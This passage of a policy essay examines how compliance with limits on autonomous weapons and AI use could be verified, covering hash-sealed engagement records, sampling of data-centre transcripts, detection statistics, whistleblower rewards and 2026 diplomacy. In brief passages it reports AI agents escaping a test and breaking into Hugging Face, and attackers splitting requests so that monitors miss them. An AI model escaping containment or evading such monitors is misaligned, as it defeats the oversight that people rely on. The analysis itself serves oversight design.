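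If inspectors check drones before they are used, a government can show them a compliant drone and change its software after they leave. Harack and colleagues, citing a 2022 paper by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, call this the software update problem. If an update takes five minutes per drone, 100 technicians could convert a fleet of 10,000 in a little over eight hours. Armies also update their software often for legitimate reasons, so seeing technicians plug in laptops would be very weak evidence of a violation.

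### Proving that a drone cannot act alone

Harack and colleagues analyse four ways a government might still prove that its weapons follow the rules. One is to show that the AI cannot fire the weapon. The government would reveal enough of the hardware design, perhaps to a neutral expert, to prove that the computer running the AI has no connection to the trigger. The expert would probably have to examine real drones too, and repeat the check in some form across the fleet.

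Somebody could rewire the drones after the first inspection, although a second inspection, an informant or captured wreckage might expose this. It would be harder to rule out that a computer, instead of a pilot, is sending the order to fire over the radio link. Even then, the restriction would have some effect, because the drone would have to stay in contact with the computer, and an enemy could jam the signal.

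This method suits drones that carry missiles, because engineers can keep the trigger separate from the steering. It works much less well for exploding drones, which attack by flying into their targets. Once such a drone is armed, any software that can steer it can also control what it hits.

The inspection would also help an enemy. Harack and colleagues think that nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an adversary find countermeasures, and the wiring between the radio and the trigger would be particularly useful to anyone trying to block the pilot's commands. They suggest that special equipment might limit what inspectors see, as it did under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when American inspectors at a Soviet factory used X-rays to check missiles inside their canisters. But the permitted and banned missiles differed in size, which is much easier to check from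 outside than a circuit.

A government could instead show that the drone's hardware has too little computing power, memory, internal data speed or electricity for full autonomy. Any such limit would soon be out of date. Software that recognises vehicles already runs on phones, and crude autonomy needs even less computing power. Israel's Harpy, a drone from around 1990, homes in on enemy radar signals and dives on the transmitter without a pilot. An enemy would also learn from the check what the drone can do when it loses its radio link, and therefore whether jamming would stop it.

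Harack and colleagues think both checks are technically possible but doubt that governments would tolerate them. The transparency–security trade-off is severe here because inspectors would be examining the weapon itself.

### Proving which software is installed

An agreement could also let drones carry capable software but restrict which software they run. Inspectors would approve a model and later confirm that the drones were running it. Even approving the model would be hard, because an owner can retrain one cheaply.

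To confirm that a drone was running the approved model, inspectors could have its hardware report the model's hash, which changes if anyone alters the file. They would need physical access to the drone and a reason to trust the hardware. Harack and colleagues know of no existing hardware that could provide this check for weapons, and they optimistically estimate that developing it would take several years of focused work. They also consider chips that run only licensed models, and a design that permanently ties one model to one drone. The permanent tie would solve the software update problem by ruling out updates, but an army at war would need updates if its enemy kept changing tactics.

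The main risk is that the model would leak. An enemy who copied it, either during an inspection or from a crashed drone, could study how it recognises a tank and build decoys to fool it. Encryption might prevent this if the drone destroyed the key whenever someone tampered with it. But inspectors would still want to check the model's hash on a damaged drone after an attack, so the hardware would have to preserve the hash while protecting the model.

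### Records that the owner cannot rewrite

The remaining approach is to check how an army used its weapons. One version would put simple rules on the chip, much as civilian GPS receivers shut down at speeds and altitudes typical of missiles. Armies are unlikely to accept weapons that might switch off in battle, and they could study the rules on their own chips to look for ways around them.

Gubrud and Altmann propose keeping records instead. They think it is virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode hidden in its software, so they would have each army prove afterwards that a person ordered a particular attack. Their system would work like this:

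1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a code, perhaps stored in a physical key, and the weapon does not work without both.
2. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the commands it receives, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls.
3. When the operator orders an attack, the system saves the stretch of recording that leads up to the order and includes it. The operator's own government keeps this record.
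4. A tamper-proof device called a "glass box", whose design is public, calculates a hash of the record and stores it with the time of the order.
5. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired.
6. International inspectors visit periodically to collect the hashes and times and to check that the boxes work.
7. If anyone later questions an attack, the government produces the record, and the inspectors calculate its hash again.

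The record passes if it meets two conditions:

hash of the record produced = hash stored at the time

time of the order < time of the shot

Inspectors cannot reconstruct the video from a hash, so they learn nothing about the attack until the government opens the record. If the government edited the record before then, the hashes would no longer match. If the opened record shows that the shot came before the order, inspectors can conclude that the order did not cause it.

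Anyone who stole the inspectors' database could see how often an army was firing and when, because the database would contain times as well as hashes. Gubrud and Altmann are therefore too optimistic when they say that a thief would find only strings of gibberish. Harack and colleagues describe a remedy in which the army combines the hashes from many weapons into a single hash and hands it over daily or weekly. That hash commits the army to every record without revealing how many there are.

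### What the records would miss

A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the attack, but the record may have been misleading from the start. For example, an army could have software choose the targets and a soldier press the button each time. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to hold fire unless he or she has enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment.

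Modern armies may already be selecting targets too fast for a person to make a real decision about each one. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) relays Washington Post reporting that American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One team checking 1,000 targets in a day would have about 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams dividing the same targets would have about 29 minutes for each, which might be enough for a real decision. Engagement records would at least show how long the operator looked at each target, so an agreement could set a minimum time.

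The records would also cover only weapons that have the boxes. In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed requiring governments to register every remotely operated weapon. Few countries had armed drones then, and most of those drones were large aircraft. Russia and Ukraine may now use millions of small drones a year, and many come from workshops that could easily leave out a box. An exploding drone also destroys the box it carries, so inspectors would have only the box on the console.

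A government might refuse to open a record whether or not it has broken the rules. If every violator and half of all honest armies would refuse, a refusal raises a 20% suspicion of a violation only to 33%. Honest armies have reason to refuse because inspectors would learn about their operations, staff and equipment. Waiting several years before opening the record would make much of this information less sensitive. Harack and colleagues think even such late checks might deter some abuses, though other governments may not trust a system that lets the accused wait that long.

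In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann add routine inspections of the sites where armies develop, test and keep autonomous weapons, and rely on national intelligence to find any large secret programme. They had argued in 2013 that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide. That argument is weaker now because an army can run new targeting software on video from its piloted drones and compare the software's choices with the pilots', without letting it fire.

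Even with these gaps, keeping records looks like the most practical of the four approaches. Harack and colleagues say it needs no speculative technology. It also still works after a software update because it checks what an army did with the weapon, while the other three approaches depend on the weapon staying unchanged after inspection.

### The UN talks of 2026

Diplomats have not yet agreed on whether there should be binding rules, let alone how to verify compliance. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

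In early September 2026, delegates met in Geneva to work on a draft text. American and Russian diplomats spent about 15 hours in a closed session removing safeguards from it, according to NV, which cites a Post report based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. They reportedly deleted requirements that the weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, that users consider ethics, and that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The US State Department and Russia's Foreign Ministry did not respond to the Post's requests for comment.

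The requirement that a person check targets was the most valuable of these for verification. An army can record such a check, but inspectors would need long access to a weapon to judge whether it was predictable.

The treaty's members met again from 16 to 21 November for a review conference. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules; a statement by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots midway through the conference put the number at 98. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates negotiated informally, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. The United States, whose military had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

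Negotiators announced a compromise on the last morning. Members will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss chair called the compromise a significant achievement, while a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws said it was disappointing but "could have been much worse", according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

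The outcome was weak, and some observers now favour an agreement outside the UN framework, but the United States, Russia and China might not join one. Governments frustrated with consensus wrote the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines that way, and those three countries never joined it. An autonomous weapons treaty without them would give nobody the right to see their engagement records. They have also been reluctant to sign much weaker texts. In early 2026, all three declined to join a declaration on the responsible military use of AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

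### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made more progress with each other, at least in their stated commitments. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A year later, an article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged President Trump and Xi to have their officials work out how to implement and verify such a promise. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

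After a three-day summit in Washington in September, the US and China announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said talks on AI would follow in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

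A channel like this could be useful after an accident such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. If a government reports its agents' escape before the other side notices, the report is fairly good evidence of an accident, because a deliberate attacker would usually keep quiet. A report sent after an accusation is much weaker evidence. The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

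Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He called AI "SI", for "super intelligence", the term the White House said both leaders had agreed to use, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent describing the agreement in three ways in one interview. To show why the differences matter, the table applies each version to a drone that autonomously attacks one truck, and to a large air campaign that a general launches but in which AI picks every target without review.

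| Bessent's wording | Drone attacks one truck | AI picks targets in a general's campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI not "autonomous for major military actions" | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human | Probably allowed | Allowed, since a human launched it |

In the reported interview, Bessent did not mention a written text or any way to check the promise. There would be little to check under the loosest wording, because a political or military leader orders nearly every major operation anyway. To verify compliance with the strictest wording, an inspector would need something like Gubrud and Altmann's records for every strike.

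The word "involved" is also vague. It could mean approving each target, approving a general plan, or watching a screen with the power to intervene. American and Chinese specialists have been working on this kind of problem since 2019 in unofficial meetings run by the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Each team wrote its own definitions of military AI terms so that the other could see exactly what it meant, and Brookings published the first set as a glossary in August 2024. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026) set out an American and a Chinese view of steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

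### The case for starting with an unverified pledge

Gubrud and Altmann support starting with a declaration in which governments promise not to develop, test, produce or use fully autonomous weapons. This would set a standard and give them time to add detailed limits as they understood the technology better. Gubrud and Altmann point out that governments regularly respect several bans that have no compliance measures, including those on dumdum bullets, blinding lasers, and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays.

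These precedents are encouraging but only loosely comparable. None of the banned weapons was likely to decide a battle, so governments gave up little by renouncing them. The Soviet Union thought biological weapons were worth having, and it broke an unverified ban on them for almost two decades. Autonomy could also be worth having, especially where jamming cuts drones off from their pilots, and an army that kept a promise of human control might then lose to one that didn't.

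An unverified pledge should therefore hold best where cheating brings little advantage. Nuclear launch decisions are a good example, because leaders have little reason to hand them to a machine. CNAS (2026), an American research organisation, suggests that Trump begin there, by reaffirming human control and moving talks about AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. A pledge about drones in the middle of a war would be much more fragile.

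Even a fragile pledge would give officers and engineers a stated rule to cite when they object to an order or report a violation. But governments might treat the pledge as proof of restraint and stop looking for violations. Publishing one agreed text in both languages would reduce that risk a little, since each side could see what the other had promised. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

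The United States and China could also start sealing their engagement records before they agree on inspections. Each army would keep its own records and deposit only the combined hashes with the other side or a neutral body. If the two governments agreed to inspections in 2032, for example, inspectors could use the hashes to check that nobody had rewritten a record sealed in 2027, which they would otherwise have no way to do.

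## Checking how AI is used: data-centre records, warrants and whistleblowers

Sealed records could also help verify how AI is used in data centres. A company that runs a model for customers can record every request and reply, as Anthropic's logs showed in 2025. Inspectors could later check some of those records. Harack and colleagues describe how this might work between governments that don't trust each other.

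### A plan, a transcript and a random sample

Their scheme has four steps:

1. The owner of the data centre submits an *inference plan*, which declares what model it will run, on what hardware and for what purposes. The plan can forbid topics such as chemical weapons, limit the computing power each user gets, and reserve sensitive work for certain users, such as approved security testers.
2. The data centre saves a *transcript* of each exchange, with at least the request, the reply and the model's hash. It gives the inspectors only a hash of the transcript.
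3. The inspectors choose transcripts at random. They choose only after receiving the hashes, so the owner can't prepare clean versions of the ones they ask for.
4. The chosen transcripts go to a neutral facility whose computers both sides have examined. Software there checks each transcript against its hash, looks for forbidden requests and reports only the result.

The neutral facility protects the owner, because the transcripts may contain customers' secrets, and the inspectors, because an owner who saw their tests could learn how to word a forbidden request so that it passed. Harack and colleagues think that even an army could use such a system to show it was following the rules without revealing anything else, including where its computers were.

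The facility could also rerun a sampled request on the declared model to confirm that this model produced the original reply. Reproducing the reply exactly is technically difficult, but Harack and colleagues expect it to be possible with effort.

A dishonest owner could leave a forbidden exchange out of the records. To prevent this, equipment at the edge of the data centre would have to record a hash of everything that went in or out. Inspectors could also check how the chips' time was used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this method for training, where the owner shows that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a large training run.

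Accounting for chip time works much less well for checking how AI is used, because using AI takes so little chip time. If a data centre with 10,000 chips accounted for 99% of their time, 2,400 chip-hours a day would still be missing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's test network cost $168, which would buy 42 chip-hours at $4 each. The missing 1% would be enough for 57 such attacks a day.

### How many requests to check

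If a share *p* of requests is forbidden, inspectors check *n* at random, and their software recognises a share *r* of the forbidden ones it sees, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p × r)^n

Suppose one request in 100,000 is forbidden and the software recognises every forbidden request. Checking 300,000 requests then gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the software also wrongly flags 0.1% of permitted requests, the inspectors will get about 300 false alarms along with an average of three real violations, so only about one alert in 100 will be genuine.

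The table shows what happens when the software recognises fewer of the forbidden requests.

| Share recognised | Chance of success with 300,000 checks | Checks needed for 95% | False alarms from those checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 300,000 | 300 |
| Half | 78% | 600,000 | 600 |
| One in 10 | 26% | 3 million | 3,000 |
| One in 100 | 3% | 30 million | 30,000 |

A slower second check could remove most of the false alarms. If it cleared 99% of the harmless requests and kept 90% of the forbidden ones, the 300 false alarms in the first row would fall to three, and the chance of finding a violation would fall only to 93%. This assumes the two checks make different mistakes, but both would probably flag a harmless request that looks exactly like an attack.

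Violations that need very few requests are harder to catch. Suppose that a data centre handles a billion requests, 100 of which help someone design a weapon. Inspectors who checked 300,000 requests at random would have only a 3% chance of finding any of the 100, and they would have to check 30 million for a 95% chance. Harack and colleagues argue that use is harder to regulate than training partly because a small amount of use may be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of all use.

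Sampling works better against AI agents, because an agent sends a new request for nearly every step. The agents that broke into Hugging Face carried out about 17,600 actions. If each action took one request and those requests were hidden among a billion others, a random sample of 300,000 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time, though the software would still have to recognise it.

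### Requests that look harmless

Recognising an attack would be difficult. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign split their attacks into small tasks that each looked innocent. If the software recognised only 2% of an agent's 17,600 requests as part of an attack, the chance of detecting the attack would fall from over 99% to 10%.

Inspectors could respond by sampling whole accounts, so that the software could analyse all the pieces together. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an attacker and the software recognised every such account, checking 30,000 accounts at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. A 0.1% false-positive rate would produce only about 30 false alarms, but each could expose months of an innocent person's conversations. Attackers could also divide the work among many accounts or several companies' models.

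A security tester and a criminal can send a model the same request, so even a complete transcript may not show whether the request broke the rules. An inference plan could require testers to file the network owner's written consent before they start. An attacker could forge the consent, but inspectors could check it with the owner, and a forgery would be good evidence of bad intent.

### Hardware that nobody declared

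The scheme reveals nothing about undeclared computers, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge. A government planning a forbidden attack can choose where to run it, and has good reason to avoid data centres whose transcripts foreign inspectors sample. If there were a 10% chance that it used declared hardware anyway, a 95% reliable check would have only a 9.5% chance of catching it. The scheme would work better against criminals and small groups that rely on commercial models.

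MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) gives the registration threshold in one detailed proposal for a treaty to halt the development of superhuman AI. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, about the number in two ordinary AI servers. The 2026 revision also covers clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

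This is a very low threshold for a compute restriction. The hypothetical rack of 32 chips in a military intelligence office would exceed it if each chip were at least as powerful as an H100. But a cluster of exactly 16 H100s would not have to register, and its memory could hold a model with one terabyte of weights.

MIRI set its limits to prevent secret training, which is much harder to hide than use. Training a leading model on unregistered clusters would require tens of thousands of them, and MIRI calculates that the memory limit makes this almost twice as expensive. Technicians would have to visit every site, and any technician might reveal the project. A government that already had a model and wanted to use it for cyberattacks might need only one site and a few trusted people.

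A lower threshold would still depend on owners declaring their machines, and MIRI's researchers wanted a limit that ordinary people would never break by accident.

### Which of Scher's 28 methods carry over

Some ways of finding violations don't require a register. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that could help enforce a ban on certain AI research. Eight are for secret projects, 12 are for organisations that have declared themselves, and five are for declared chips. The other three are meant to stop dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

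Scher was writing about research, but several of the methods would also work for banned uses.

| Method | Useful against banned uses? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Yes | A small team may contain nobody willing to talk |
| Intelligence gathering | Yes | There is little equipment to look for |
| International search warrants | Partly | Suspects can erase files quickly |
| Sting operations | Yes, against criminals and companies | Military units rarely recruit strangers |
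| Auditors and record-keeping | Yes, at AI companies | They cover only declared organisations |
| Checking requests to models | Yes | It covers only declared chips |
| Registering work in advance | Yes, for security tests | Testers may not want to reveal their clients |
| Review before publication | No | Attackers have no need to publish |
| Monitoring chip design and manufacture | No | Existing chips are powerful enough |

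Registering work in advance could be particularly useful for cyber operations. Scher notes that registration makes excuses less believable, because someone who does forbidden research has usually also avoided registering it. If professional testers had to register each test with a neutral body, an attacker could no longer explain an unregistered break-in as a routine test. The register would need good protection, since a thief could use it to find out which companies were looking for weaknesses.

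AI use is harder to police than AI research in two ways. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so investigators would have a limited group to watch, but far more people can download an open-weight model and misuse it. Research also tends to leave notes and failed experiments behind, while someone who uses a finished model may leave only logs.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, even for research. About half of the new methods behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, and he knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. As AI does more of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people, so there will be fewer potential informants. Agents that can carry out cyberattacks on their own have the same effect.

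### Paying and protecting whistleblowers

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective way to find secret projects. He suggests anonymous reporting channels, asylum for informants and their families, and rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

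*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what motivates whistleblowers and how reporting works, to help policymakers design such a programme for AI. But past cases can't show how many other people knew about wrongdoing and kept quiet, which is the figure a verifier most needs.

Rewards for whistleblowers would help most in large projects. Suppose each member of a secret team of 20 has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one member reports it is about 2%. If rewards and protection made each person ten times as likely to report, that chance would rise to 18%. In a team of 200, the same change would raise the chance from 18% to 87%.

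Whistleblowing also depends on which disclosures the law protects. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that California's main whistleblower law protects workers who report a violation of a law or regulation, but not those who report a serious danger to the public that breaks no existing law. A government that made an international promise without passing a matching law could therefore leave workers who report breaches of that promise unprotected. Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* describes more specific rules in California's SB 53 and in bills in Illinois and New York. The Illinois bill would stop large developers from enforcing agreements that prevent staff from reporting critical risks, and the New York bill would require anonymous reporting channels.

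Such laws are designed for company employees. An officer in a military cyber unit who contacted foreign inspectors might face prosecution for revealing state secrets, or worse, and could probably report safely only after leaving the country.

### Warrants and the cost to privacy

A tip from an insider could justify a search. Scher proposes international warrants to search buildings, files and computers, perhaps approved by an international judge whom the host country had accepted in advance. The searches could follow the model of challenge inspections so that no one is warned beforehand. However, a warrant would be of little use if managed access let the host log off its computers.

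Governments that have never requested a challenge inspection seem unlikely to let a foreign judge order searches of their intelligence services. National warrants are more realistic. They work well against criminals and companies because police can arrive without notice, but a government is unlikely to search its own army on another country's behalf.

Judges would also need better evidence than a software alert. If only one alert in 100 were genuine, searching the home of every flagged user would mean searching about 99 innocent households for each guilty one. Anonymous tips would need checking too, since some would come from rivals or people with a grudge.

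Scher also lists polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. He argues that even a weak signal could be a useful reason to investigate further. That is doubtful when violators are rare. If ten people out of 10,000 were breaking the rules, and a test caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would flag eight violators and 999 innocent people.

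Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression or surveillance, or to suppress legitimate research. The danger is greatest when software checks the content of everyone's requests. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, and a government could quietly add dissent to the list of forbidden topics. Using such software to enforce a ban on AI surveillance would be especially perverse, because the software would itself read the whole population's conversations.

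Whistleblower programmes pose much less of this risk, because they don't require monitoring people who have done nothing suspicious. Sampling a small share of requests in a sealed facility is less intrusive than checking all of them, but it catches fewer violations. Governments would have to decide how many violations they were willing to miss in exchange for privacy.

### What AI companies have accepted

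American AI companies have promised some monitoring and outside auditing, though not for any foreign government's benefit. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, part of SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

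Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that the models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an external auditor should assess them independently. A committee of independent board members should oversee the whole arrangement.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and it mentions future laws only vaguely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In October, the government's new AI task force told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

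The companies agreed on dates in early December. They will form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Their promise about the board is weaker, because they only "will aim" to have the committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

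External audits could catch failures like those at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when staff saw warnings about escaping agents and let the test continue. But each company will hire its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason not to upset the company. The auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord gives foreign governments no right to see the results. The accord also does nothing to stop a government from using AI for attacks, or to control open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

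An auditor could test much of Harack and colleagues' scheme inside one company. The auditor would first secretly add some forbidden requests of its own. The company would then commit to its transcripts by handing over their hashes, and the auditor would choose a sample to check. The auditor could then measure how many forbidden requests the checking software missed and how many innocent ones it flagged. Negotiators would need both figures to decide how large a sample an international agreement should require.
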